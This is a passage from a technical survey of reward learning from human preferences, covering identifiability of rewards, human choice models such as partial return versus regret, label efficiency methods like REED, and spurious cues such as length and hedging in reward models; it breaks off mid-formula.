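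A majority vote can also pick the wrong policy. Suppose one policy always earns a reward of 1, while another earns 0 with probability 60% and 3 with probability 40%, which averages 1.2. A judge who never errs, shown one sample from each, prefers the steady policy 60% of the time, so the majority vote picks the worse policy. The noise in a Bradley–Terry judge's choices lowers that figure to 49%, so the better policy narrowly wins. Zhang and Ying propose having people compare larger batches, whose averages lie closer to each policy's true value. They concede that people may not be good at adding up a large batch in their heads.

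The method also needs new human votes in every round, yet it guarantees only that the policy approaches a point where small changes no longer help. The bound grows with the square root of the number of parameters, so a network with a billion parameters adds a factor of about 32,000. A fitted reward model relies on a questionable curve, but it needs no new votes while the policy trains.

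## What could unlimited comparisons tell us about the reward?

With enough answers and the right model of the errors, a learner can average out random noise, but some questions about the reward stay open however many answers it gets. A reward function is identifiable from a kind of data if an unlimited supply of that data would single it out. More often, unlimited data only narrow the possibilities to a set of reward functions that all predict exactly the same answers. *UBP2* (2026), which presents a method for learning from fewer preferences, therefore reserves the phrase "true reward" for the unobserved function and studies a proxy from the same set.

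When people compare a language model's responses to the same prompt, any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt cancels out. Unlimited comparisons would therefore show how much better one answer to a medical question is than another, but not whether either is better than a given answer about a recipe. This does no harm in reinforcement learning, because the policy only chooses among responses to one prompt at a time. It matters if engineers use the score as an absolute measure of quality, for instance to decide which answers are too poor to send.

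Fixing an absolute scale requires a question other than which response is better. The reward model in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response a normal distribution of quality, with its own mean and standard deviation. Comparisons can't determine these values, because the model's predictions stay the same if every mean shifts by the same amount, or if all the means and standard deviations are multiplied by the same positive number. The paper proves that the values can be determined from the probabilities that each response exceeds two fixed thresholds. For example, if a response exceeds a threshold of 1 half the time, its mean is 1. If it also exceeds a threshold of 0 84% of the time, its standard deviation is about 1.

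### Changes to the reward that leave the data unchanged

The reward can be more ambiguous in tasks with many steps. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse and colleagues work out how ambiguous it is. They write $R(s,a,s')$ for the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in state $s'$, and ask which changes to $R$ would leave a given kind of data unchanged.

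Two such changes are familiar from single responses: adding a constant to every reward, and rescaling, which multiplies every reward by the same positive number. A third, potential shaping, needs several steps. It replaces the reward with

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor and the potential $\Phi$ assigns any number to each state, except that it must be 0 wherever the task ends. The potential acts like height on a hill. Without discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the agent earns a bonus for each metre it climbs and pays it back on the way down, so the total bonus depends only on where the agent starts and stops. Over a complete run, the total reward changes by $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the starting state. Every run from that state changes by the same amount, and their order survives.

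The fourth change, which Skalse and colleagues call $S'$-redistribution, moves reward from one possible outcome of an action to another while keeping the average the same. For example, if a shortcut is equally likely to lead to a clear road or a traffic jam, a reward of 10 for the clear road and 0 for the jam has the same average as 0 for the clear road and 10 for the jam.

The table gives their main results. "Noisy" means that errors follow the Bradley–Terry model with a known reliability, or its equivalent for choosing actions.

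| Unlimited data of this kind | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only the rewards of steps that cannot happen |
| Noisy comparisons of complete runs | Potential shaping with the same potential at every starting state, and the rewards of steps that no run can reach |
| Errorless comparisons of fragments of any length | At least rescaling; in some tasks, any distortion that preserves the order of the rewards and keeps zero at zero |
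| Noisy demonstrations | Potential shaping and $S'$-redistribution |
| Demonstrations of every best action, without errors | Any change that keeps the same actions best |

The surprisingly strong result in the first row depends on comparisons that few people would think to ask for, such as one step against an empty fragment in which nothing happens. How often people prefer the step then gives its reward directly, because the noise in their choices depends on how strong their preference is. If the learner doesn't know how reliable people are, the overall scale of the reward is also undetermined.

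One demonstration is more informative than one comparison, but unlimited demonstrations reveal less about the reward than unlimited comparisons because demonstrations show only how good an action is relative to the alternatives in the same state. Potential shaping lowers the value of every action in state $s$ by the same $\Phi(s)$, so the demonstrator behaves as before. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the corresponding result for rewards that depend on the state and action. If the reward depends on the state alone, demonstrations can determine it up to an added constant, but only if the environment's dynamics meet a further condition.

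### When the remaining ambiguity matters

If every reward that fits the data leads to the same behaviour, the learner can pick any of them. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that two rewards rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by potential shaping, rescaling and $S'$-redistribution. Noisy demonstrations leave the reward ambiguous only in these ways, so the ambiguity is harmless when training a policy in the same environment.

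Errorless demonstrations give a weaker guarantee. Suppose three actions have true rewards of 3, 2 and 0. A perfect demonstrator always takes the first, but this choice fits rewards of 3, 0 and 2 equally well. Both rewards have the same best policy, so a learner that finds it loses no reward. But training often stops short of the best policy, and a KL penalty keeps some probability on other actions. In either case, the wrong reward would favour the worst action over the second best.

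Reusing a reward in a different environment is riskier. If the road in the shortcut example is now clear 90% of the time, the shortcut is worth 9 on average with rewards of 10 for a clear road and 0 for a jam, but only 1 if those rewards are swapped. Demonstrations in the old environment fitted both versions equally well. Changing the discount factor causes a similar problem. If a reward is fitted at $\gamma = 0.99$ and reused at $\gamma = 0.98$, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and each arrival in state $s'$ earns a spurious bonus of $0.01\,\Phi(s')$. With a potential of 1,000, that is 10 per visit, and the demonstrations put no limit on the potential.

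This is why Skalse and Abate can prove that even a slight change in dynamics or discounting removes every guarantee. They measure how differently two rewards rank policies on a scale from 0 to 1, and the rewards that fit the old demonstrations include some at distance 1 in the new environment. The theorem covers the worst of these rewards, and a learner may pick a better one, depending on its inductive bias. The result on dynamics also requires a reward that can depend on an action's outcome as well as on the action itself.

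Comparisons avoid the problem with the shortcut, since people see whether the road was clear. Demonstrations from several environments also help, because a reward has to explain the behaviour in all of them. Mixing types of data within one environment helps less than one might hope. Skalse and colleagues show that combining sources narrows the set of possible rewards whenever each source resolves an ambiguity that the other doesn't, but most of the sources they studied leave similar ambiguities.

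### An agent that gains by never finishing

The ambiguity of an added constant is less harmless than it sounds. Suppose each step in a task loses 1 point and reaching the goal earns 10. From four steps away, walking straight to the goal earns $-4 + 10 = 6$, and wandering only loses points.

Now suppose people compare segments of three steps each. One segment reaches the goal on its last step and totals 7, while the other wanders and totals −3, a gap of 10. Adding 1.5 to the reward of every step raises every segment's total by 4.5. The two totals become 11.5 and 1.5, and the gap is still 10, so no number of such comparisons can detect the addition.

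With the addition, however, each step earns 0.5 instead of $-1$. Walking straight to the goal now earns $4 \times 0.5 + 10 = 12$, while an agent that wanders for 25 steps has earned 12.5 and still has the 10 to collect. Without discounting, the agent always earns more by putting off finishing for one more step. With discounting, the best policy depends on $\gamma$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, wandering forever is worth $0.5/(1-0.99) = 50$, while stepping into the goal from the next square is worth 10.5, so the best policy never finishes. At $\gamma = 0.9$, wandering is worth only 5, so the agent goes to the goal.

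Adding $c$ to every step's reward would be harmless in a task that never ends, because it would be potential shaping with $\Phi = -c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state. In a task that can end, it is not potential shaping, because the potential must be 0 at the end. Stopping early then gives up the extra reward from later steps.

Comparing segments of different lengths reveals the added constant. Under the original reward, one step of wandering totals −1 and three steps total −3, so a person who judges by totals prefers the single step 88% of the time. Under the altered reward, the totals are 0.5 and 1.5, and the figure drops to 27%. Another remedy is to give every episode the same length, so that an added constant changes every total by the same amount. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* suggests that this ambiguity may partly explain why researchers so often use fixed-length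 episodes.

### What do people compare?

These results all assume that the learner knows how rewards produce answers. If the learner is uncertain about that too, many more rewards fit the comparisons. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) considers people who may attend only partly to the difference between two options and may lean towards one by default. Partial attention acts like low reliability, so it can make a large reward gap look small. A default can make a gap appear where there is none. The paper proves that comparison frequencies alone cannot separate these explanations, and that neither a larger network nor more data of the same kind would help.

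Most work on comparisons between segments of behaviour assumes that people compare partial returns, the sums of the rewards within each segment. But Knox and colleagues argue in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people also consider where a segment starts and where it leads. In one of their examples, one car is speeding towards a brick wall that it has not yet hit, and another escapes a crash with a scrape. Only the second car has lost any reward so far, so the partial-return model predicts a preference for the car that is about to crash.

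They propose that people compare regret, the amount by which a segment falls short of the best possible behaviour. Let $V^*(s)$ be the total reward that the best policy would collect from state $s$ onwards. When actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, a segment from $s_0$ to $s_n$ with rewards $r_t$ has

$$\text{regret} = V^*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_n)\Big).$$

In the goal task, $V^*$ is 8 at two steps from the goal, 6 at four steps and 4 at six. Suppose two segments start four steps away, and one moves two steps closer while the other moves two steps farther away. Both have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts that people choose each one half the time. Their regrets are $6-(-2+8)=0$ and $6-(-2+4)=4$, so the regret model predicts that people choose the first 98% of the time.

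The formula also shows that the negative of the regret is the partial return plus $V^*(s_n) - V^*(s_0)$, the term that potential shaping adds when the potential is $V^*$. Someone who judges by regret is therefore in effect adding up a shaped version of the reward. The two models agree whenever both segments start in the same state and run to the end of the task. This happens when people compare a language model's whole responses to the same prompt. The models can disagree when people judge unfinished stretches of behaviour.

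When outcomes are uncertain, regret depends on how good the decision was. Buying a lottery ticket that wins has a high partial return, but it was still a bad bet. A third model, change in expected return, uses the formula above even when outcomes are random, so the purchase scores higher because the ticket happened to win.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on regret always identify the set of best policies. Segments containing only best actions have zero regret and all others have positive regret, so the segments that people rank highest show which actions are best in every state. This holds with or without noise. The comparisons would also reveal a constant added to the reward. In the goal task at $\gamma = 0.99$, for example, the altered reward makes wandering optimal, so it predicts that people will be indifferent between moving closer to the goal and moving away,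 which their comparisons would contradict.

The partial-return model has no such guarantee for segments of equal length. It also cannot identify the discount factor when segments are one step long, since nothing in them is discounted. These limits don't contradict the first row of the table, because Skalse and colleagues allow fragments of any length and take the discount factor as known. Their standard is also stricter, since it requires ranking all policies correctly, not only identifying the best ones.

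The regret model assumes that people can tell good decisions from bad ones, and it requires the learner to work out the best possible behaviour for every candidate reward. *SP3O* (2026) objects that this presupposes knowledge of how the environment works. It proposes an intermediate model that accounts for the value of what comes after a segment but requires less of that knowledge.

### Evidence from a delivery game

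To see which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues taught workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a game in which a van crosses a 10-by-10 grid. The reward is 50 for reaching the destination and −50 for hitting a sheep. Each move earns −1 or −2 depending on the road surface, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. Because the experimenters had set the rewards and taught them to the players, they could calculate each segment's partial return and regret. After removing players who had misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

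The average logarithmic loss, which is also used to fit reward models, measures how well each model predicts these preferences. The loss is 0.69 for guessing, 0.62 for partial return and 0.57 for regret. The regret model therefore typically gave the recorded answer a probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return. Regret describes the preferences better, but both models leave most of the variation unexplained. Among pairs with the same difference in partial return, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more, which is more direct evidence for the regret model.

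The choice of model also affected the learned rewards. With a few hundred preferences or more, both models led to near-optimal policies, but with about 18 to 90 preferences, the regret model did so more often. The partial-return model also relied on a second batch of comparisons, in which the researchers had some segments end early to expose any constant added to the reward. Without that batch, its policies did worse than choosing moves at random.

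Researchers who simulate human answers must also choose a model of how people answer. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates comparisons of complete runs, because labelling short segments by their partial return does not match human judgements. But one judgement on a long run gives little indication of which steps led to it.

### Changing how people answer

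Engineers can also keep the preference model as it is and try to change how people turn their values into answers, without changing the values themselves. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried this with the same delivery game.

In the first experiment, they showed 39 people each segment's partial return and 43 people its regret, while 42 saw neither. This was a proof of concept, since no real interface could show quantities calculated from an unknown reward. In the second, they trained 10 people to calculate partial return and 10 to calculate regret, with practice and feedback, and compared them with 10 who had no such training. In a follow-up, they trained new groups of 10 on the delivery game and then tested them on a space game with different rewards. In the last experiment in the table, they changed only the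 question. Nine people answered "Which path do you prefer?", nine "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" and nine "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

The table shows the percentage of answers that matched the intended model, first without and then with the intervention.

| Intervention | Towards partial return | Towards regret |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the quantity | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
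| Training | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, then a new game | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Rewording the question | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

Without any intervention, regret matched people's answers better than partial return in all four experiments, which supports the earlier finding but also left less room to move people towards regret. People trained to use regret rated their agreement with the rule at 6.3 out of 7, against 4.2 for those trained to use partial return. But in the follow-up, the regret group found it harder to concentrate, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret in an unfamiliar game tired them.

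Rewording the question is the easiest intervention, but it had the least reliable effect. In another version of the game, where tunnels sent the van to random places, neither new wording produced a significant shift towards its intended model. A question aimed at change in expected return instead moved people significantly towards the regret model.

The larger effects in the table are convincing, but the samples are small. The significance tests treat hundreds of answers as separate observations, although most experiments had only nine or ten people per group, each giving about 50 answers. The researchers also excluded many participants for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention, including 33 of the 60 in the rewording experiment. In the training experiment, they excluded 9 of 19 people from the partial-return group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the groups may have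 differed in more than their training.

When people's answers fitted the preference model better, the learned reward usually produced a nearly optimal policy more often. The exception was training people to use partial return, which made their answers fit the model much better but often led to rewards that produced poor policies. The segments in this experiment were mostly random moves of equal length, and few ended early, so the data did little to rule out a constant added to the reward. When the researchers added 50 artificial comparisons in which one van reached the destination early and the other was still driving, the partial-return model succeeded more often at every dataset size.

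Oddly, the partial-return model did well on answers from people trained to use regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that it had learned something other than the reward. Fitting the partial-return model to answers based on regret recovers the shaped reward, which has the same best policies as the true reward. That can't be the whole explanation, because comparing equal-length segments can't reveal a constant added to the shaped reward either. But it changes what the fitted numbers mean. In the goal task, the shaped reward is 0 for every step towards the goal, including the last, and −2 for every step away. An agent that maximises it walks straight to the goal, but anyone who read the numbers as the true reward would conclude that reaching the goal was worth nothing.

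## Which regularities in the world make a few labels enough?

Identifiability assumes unlimited answers from people, but real datasets are tiny. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{470}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, while OpenAI collected rankings on about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT. People's judgements of a few responses must therefore generalise to all the others, and whether they can depends on the form of the true reward.

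### Without structure, labels do not generalise

Suppose a system can face 1,000 situations, each good or bad, and a person labels 100 of them without error. There are $2^{1000}$ ways to label all the situations, and $2^{900}$ of these match the person's labels. Any situation the person did not label is good in exactly half of these remaining labelings, because each labeling can be paired with one that differs only in that situation. If all labelings were equally likely at the start, the probability that the situation is good is still 50%, and any learning method will average 450 correct guesses on the 900 unlabeled situations.

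This is the no-free-lunch theorem for supervised learning, the branch of machine learning that fits functions to labelled examples. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, give a version for any finite set of labels $Y$. If all functions $f$ are equally likely, then for every unlabelled situation $x$ and every label $y$,

$$P\big(f(x)=y \mid \text{the labels seen so far}\big) = \frac{1}{|Y|},$$

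so every algorithm has an expected error rate of $1 - 1/|Y|$ on the unlabelled situations. An algorithm that predicts the opposite of whatever the labels suggest does as well as any other. More labels don't help with the situations that remain, and after 999 of them the last situation is still a coin toss. Comparisons have the same limit. If every response had its own independently drawn reward, a million comparisons among 100 responses would reveal nothing about how the other 900 rank against one another.

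### Ten features change the answer

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of ten known features, such as correctness, length and politeness. A person scores 100 situations, and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the labelled situations are typical of the rest, an ordinary least-squares fit predicts the reward of an unlabelled situation with an error of about $\sqrt{10/100} = 0.32$ points, compared with 1 point if the person scored it once. The fit is more accurate because it uses all 100 scores to estimate only ten weights.

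The weighted sum matters as much as the small number of features. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 possible combinations, so each of 1,000 situations could have a different combination. If the reward could be any function of the combination, the no-free-lunch theorem would apply again.

Theorists often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features because this is tractable. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) makes this assumption and notes that other rewards need an extra error term for their distance from the best weighted sum. More labels reduce the error in the weights but not this extra term.

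### The objection to a uniform prior

The theorem is correct, but it depends on treating all functions as equally likely. Lattimore and Hutter object that nobody reasons this way. If the sky has been blue for a thousand years, a uniform prior over its possible colours makes green as likely as blue tomorrow.

Using a uniform prior is close to assuming that the world is random. Any function that labels 1,000 situations good or bad can be written as a list of 1,000 bits. Some functions have much shorter descriptions, such as "good whenever the answer is correct", but they are rare. There are fewer than $2^{990}$ descriptions shorter than 990 bits, so fewer than one function in 1,000 has a description that short. Under a uniform prior, the true function therefore almost certainly has no pattern to find.

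Lattimore and Hutter propose favouring simple functions instead. They use a prior that Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964, which gives each program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$ and each function the total weight of the programs that produce it. A function with a 20-bit program gets roughly a thousand times the weight of one that needs 30 bits. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) argue in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that this reconciles Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations with William of Ockham's advice to keep only the simplest.

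Lattimore and Hutter prove that, with this prior, some algorithm does better than chance when the learner has labels for all but a fixed number of situations. They call their result "extremely weak". The algorithm in the proof guesses "good" if every label so far is "good", and its whole guaranteed advantage comes from the chance that the function is constant. Also, no computer can calculate the prior exactly.

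The length of a program also depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can outweigh the evidence from a few hundred labels. Defining "polite" in terms of raw characters would take a very long program, but it would take only a few bits in a language that already has a word for it. In practice, then, learning from a few labels depends on which functions are simple for the particular learner. This is the learner's inductive bias, and engineers can shape it before anyone provides a label.

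### Smoothness and pretrained features

The weakest useful assumption is that similar behaviours have similar rewards. *UBP2* formalises this by assuming that the reward has a bounded norm $B$ in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, a space of functions built from a measure of similarity between inputs. The rewards of two inputs then differ by at most $B$ times the distance between them. With $B = 5$ and a distance of 0.1, they differ by at most 0.5.

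Smoothness alone isn't enough when the inputs have many dimensions. Dividing each of ten features into ten intervals gives ten billion cells, and a learner that relies only on nearby labels needs labels in every cell that matters. Smoothness also depends on the right measure of similarity. Adding the word "not" to a medical answer changes very few characters but may reverse the advice.

Pretraining provides a better measure. A language model that has learned to predict text already represents much of what distinguishes one answer from another, so the reward model only has to learn from people's comparisons how much things like negation and hedging matter, not what they are. *DynaCF* (2026), a paper on shortcuts in reward models, lists stronger base models, larger preference datasets and better training objectives among the recent sources of progress.

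A pretrained model has thousands of features, so many different weightings of them can fit a few thousand comparisons perfectly. When engineers train only the scalar head, each gradient step moves the weights along a combination of the feature differences between preferred and rejected responses. The weights change fastest in directions where these responses differ strongly and consistently, and they don't change in directions where the responses are the same. A few labels are enough when the directions of fastest change match what people care about.

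Pretraining can also replace some of the labels. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a pretrained model that handles images and text compares a simulated robot arm's attempts at a task, and the reward model learns from those comparisons. This saves human effort, but any systematic error in the comparisons passes into the reward.

### Features that predict what happens next

Robots seldom have an equivalent of a pretrained language model, but they produce a lot of unlabelled experience. Two sets of joint movements can both make a robot fall over even if they look unrelated as lists of numbers. A reward model that works from the raw numbers needs separate evidence about each. If its features captured the fall, labelling one as bad would also lower the other's score.

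Researchers at Apple used this idea to build a method called Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics (REED). *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022) introduced it, and *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) tested it more widely.

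1. The robot explores, and the computer stores every step as a state, an action and the state that followed.
2. One network encodes the state as a vector and another encodes the action. A third combines them into a single vector, $z$.
3. A deliberately simple predictor, such as a single linear layer, uses $z$ to guess the encoding of the next state. Training rewards a close match with the actual encoding. Because the predictor can do so little, $z$ itself has to contain the information about what the action leads to.
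4. A linear layer on top of $z$ gives the reward. The Bradley–Terry loss fits it to the comparisons and can also adjust the networks that produce $z$.
5. The policy trains on this reward and produces new experience, and the cycle repeats.

Only the fourth step uses labels. The third uses every step the robot has taken, including all those that no one has judged.

The researchers tested REED on simulated robots, using a computer to answer the comparisons according to a known true reward. They added it to PEBBLE, an established method for learning from comparisons. The table uses figures from 2022 to compare each resulting policy with one trained on the true reward. A score of 1 means that both policies earned the same average true reward over training. The two versions of REED differ in the third step. "Distillation" trains the prediction to resemble the actual next state, while the "contrastive"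 version also trains it to distinguish that state from others.

| Task | PEBBLE, 500 labels | PEBBLE, 50 labels | REED (distillation), 50 labels | REED (contrastive), 50 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking on two legs | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Walking on four legs | 0.56 | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Running | 0.86 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The best-known results with REED are 83% on the four-legged task and 66% on the two-legged one, compared with 38% and 21% without it. The 2024 paper also reports that 50 labels with REED match 500 without it on all three tasks, but the table supports this only for the four-legged task. Results on the other two fall somewhat short.

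The 83% is also less certain than the other figures. The 2024 paper repeats it in the abstract, but its table lists contrastive REED at 0.31 on that task and a rival method, Meta-Reward-Net, at 0.83. Someone may have swapped the two entries, since the 0.83 has the same standard deviation in both papers. The distillation figure is 0.65 in both papers, which is still higher than PEBBLE's score with ten times as many labels.

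How much REED helps depends on the method it is added to. With PrefPPO, another method for learning from comparisons, 50 labels gave 0.51 on the two-legged task, and REED raised this only to 0.58. On the running task it lowered the score slightly. In simulated manipulation tasks such as pressing a button, contrastive REED needed thousands of labels and helped modestly, raising the score from 0.37 to 0.49 with 2,500 labels. The distillation version collapsed. When successive observations look nearly alike, the network can predict perfectly by encoding every state as the same vector, but the resulting features are useless.

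There is good evidence that REED's benefit comes from learning the dynamics, not just from extra training. Metcalf and colleagues compared REED with an extra task based on altered camera images, which teaches the network about appearance but not about the consequences of actions. With 50 labels on the two-legged task, that alternative raised the score from 5.5% to 5.6%. All these results come from simulated labellers that judge by the sum of rewards, so they don't show how many human answers REED would save.

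### What followed REED

Comparing whole segments doesn't show which moments in them matter, but predicting the future can also help indicate this. In *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) train a transformer to predict the next state and record how much attention it gives each earlier step. They then push the reward model to divide a segment's total predicted reward among its steps in proportion to that attention. If the total is 10 and a step gets 60% of the attention, the target reward for that step is 6.

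On some manipulation tasks, this method reached 80% success with as few as half the labels earlier methods needed. It assumes that people attend to the steps that best predict the future. This assumption is plausible for a leap between platforms but can fail for mistakes. Every target has the same sign as the segment's total, so a bad stumble in an otherwise good run gets a positive target, which the comparisons have to correct.

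REED uses prediction only to shape the reward model's features. A learned dynamics model can also simulate whole behaviours, so people can compare movements that the robot has never carried out. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, first let a robot explore without labels, then fit a model of how its actions change the state. A planner uses this model to simulate many sequences of actions, scores them with the current reward model and keeps the best. The pairs that people compare also come from simulated sequences.

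In a simple maze, both this method and PEBBLE received 60 comparisons. The new method succeeded every time after 30 training runs, while PEBBLE needed 200. But the new method first used 1,000 runs to learn the dynamics, compared with 150 for PEBBLE's exploration, so it needed about three times as many runs in total for a single user. It can save runs over many users because the dynamics stay the same when the next user wants something different. If both methods reuse their exploration, these figures imply that their totals would be equal at five users. In a harder maze that the agent saw only as images, with equal exploration, the new method succeeded 25% of the time and PEBBLE always failed.

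UBP2, from 2026, learns the dynamics and the reward together from scratch. Its success rate on ten manipulation tasks, averaged over training, was 76.1%. A plain version with the same kind of dynamics model reached 62.6%, only slightly more than the roughly 61% reached by two methods without one. Most of the gain therefore came from using the model to seek out behaviour and comparisons about which UBP2's predictions are uncertain. The paper cites REED but does not test against it, so it is unclear which approach makes better use of few labels.

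Errors in the dynamics model also affect the learned reward. If a simulated robot can pass through a wall, a person may prefer that shortcut, and the reward model will learn from a comparison that could never arise in reality. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* traces how such errors distort the features of each simulated run and therefore the fitted weights. *RENEW* (2026) uses people's comparisons to correct the dynamics model itself.

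### When the wrong feature fits

A preference for simple functions can also lead the learner to the wrong one. Lattimore and Hutter give an example with the 16 strings of four bits, where the correct label is the first bit. If the learner sees labels only for the eight strings that begin with 0, the simplest rule that fits is "always 0", and it is wrong on every remaining string. With eight or so strings chosen at random, the simplest rule would very probably be the right one. (For such short strings the choice of programming language also matters, but the problem persists in larger versions.)

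Researchers call the corresponding failure in reward learning causal confusion or reward confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the video game CoinRun to illustrate the general problem. The coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, so agents can learn to run to the right instead of to get the coin, and nothing in training exposes the difference.

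*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* studies this in three simulated robot tasks. Each reward model learned from 52,326 comparisons, with every relevant feature visible.

| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
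| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In the feeding task, the spoon approached the mouth from the front in nearly all the training runs. Let $d$ be the spoon's position relative to the mouth, positive in front and negative behind. The true reward falls as the distance $|d|$ grows, but $d$ and $|d|$ are almost always the same in the training data, and the reward model learned to prefer a smaller $d$. At $d = -0.3$, behind the patient's head, a reward of $-|d|$ is $-0.3$ and a reward of $-d$ is $+0.3$, so the robot received more reward for moving past the mouth than for feeding the patient. The function $-d$ is also simpler than $-|d|$, which bends at zero, so a bias towards simplicity favours this error.

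The reaching robot learned to fold its arm and spin. Joint speed is not part of the true reward, but it was slightly correlated with reward in the training data, and spinning raised it far beyond the range the comparisons covered. Removing such irrelevant inputs greatly improved the policy. This did not help with feeding, where the misleading feature was the spoon's position, which the reward model needs. For scratching, neither more data nor a larger network solved the problem, but adding one input recording whether the robot had scratched the itch made a large difference. The network already had the information needed to calculate this, so it had lacked only a suitable feature.

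Leaving out a relevant feature can be just as damaging. In another feeding experiment, the robot succeeded 97% of the time when the reward model's inputs included all the relevant features, and 4% of the time when they left out the food. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food.

### Spurious cues in language reward models

A language reward model can learn to reward length instead of correctness, as in the South African example. It can also learn to reward confidence, because people who know the answer often sound confident. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested for such biases in five reward models, including the leader on RewardBench 2, a newer version of RewardBench.

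The length test used school mathematics problems. Each problem had a correct answer and a wrong one of similar length, averaging 171 and 184 words, and a padded version of the correct answer averaging 477 words. An older reward model did no better than chance when the lengths were similar, but often chose the correct answer once it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias, preferring the wrong answer more often when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and appear to have overcorrected.

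*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) also finds that standard reward models give lower scores to longer mathematical answers. This evidence is weaker because the longer answers may be to harder problems, whereas Fein and colleagues lengthened the same answer.

They also put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. When the correct answer had this prefix, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also preferred a blunt wrong answer to a hedged wrong answer, the opposite of what one would want from a system that people rely on for facts.

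Some of these biases are easy to remove from the features. Fein and colleagues averaged the final hidden states of hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct answers, and scaled the result to a vector $p$ of length 1. They then replaced each hidden state $h$ with

$$h - (p^\top h)\,p,$$

which deletes whatever part of it lies along $p$, before the scalar head computes the reward. This greatly reduced the biases about hedging, length and the order of answers, with no significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. It worked poorly for sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts) and for a preference for the writing style of particular language models. Pretraining makes hedging available as roughly a single direction, so a reward model can learn to penalise it from few labels, and engineers can remove it from few examples.

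Removing one cue may increase the policy's reliance on another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter language model against a reward model with a length penalty. The average response shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, training left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

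The comparison shows that the penalty caused the loss of accuracy, but not how. Lamparth and colleagues think training shifted the model from earning reward through length to earning it through confidence. Shorter answers may also leave the model less room to work out what it knows, which would lower accuracy even if the reward model had no bias towards confidence.

Their theoretical result does not depend on that explanation. They prove that no score on a fixed set of responses can distinguish a correction that removes a bias from one that moves it to another cue, even if the true reward of every response is known. The outcome depends on the responses the policy produces after training, which vary with the starting model. A useful test therefore has to use the corrected reward to train a policy or select responses, then measure both the quality of the responses and the cues the correction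 did not target. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods and found none for which all of this was reported.

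## How many comparisons are needed, and how much does choosing them well help?

The theory of how many labels a learner needs starts with the simplest structured reward, a weighted sum of known features. A formula gives the number of labels for this case, and most later results change one of its terms.

### The bound for linear rewards

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, consider $n$ comparisons between responses with $d$ features, answered according to the Bradley–Terry model. Let $R$ be the largest possible gap between two rewards. Leaving out a small regularisation term, they prove that the best-fitting weights satisfy, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

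$$\text{error} \;\le\; \frac{C}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{1}{2+e^{R}+e^{-R}}.$$

Here $C$ is a fixed constant, and the error is the root-mean-square error in the reward gaps of the pairs that people compared. (The paper's main text has half of $R$ in the exponent, but its proof uses the full range.)

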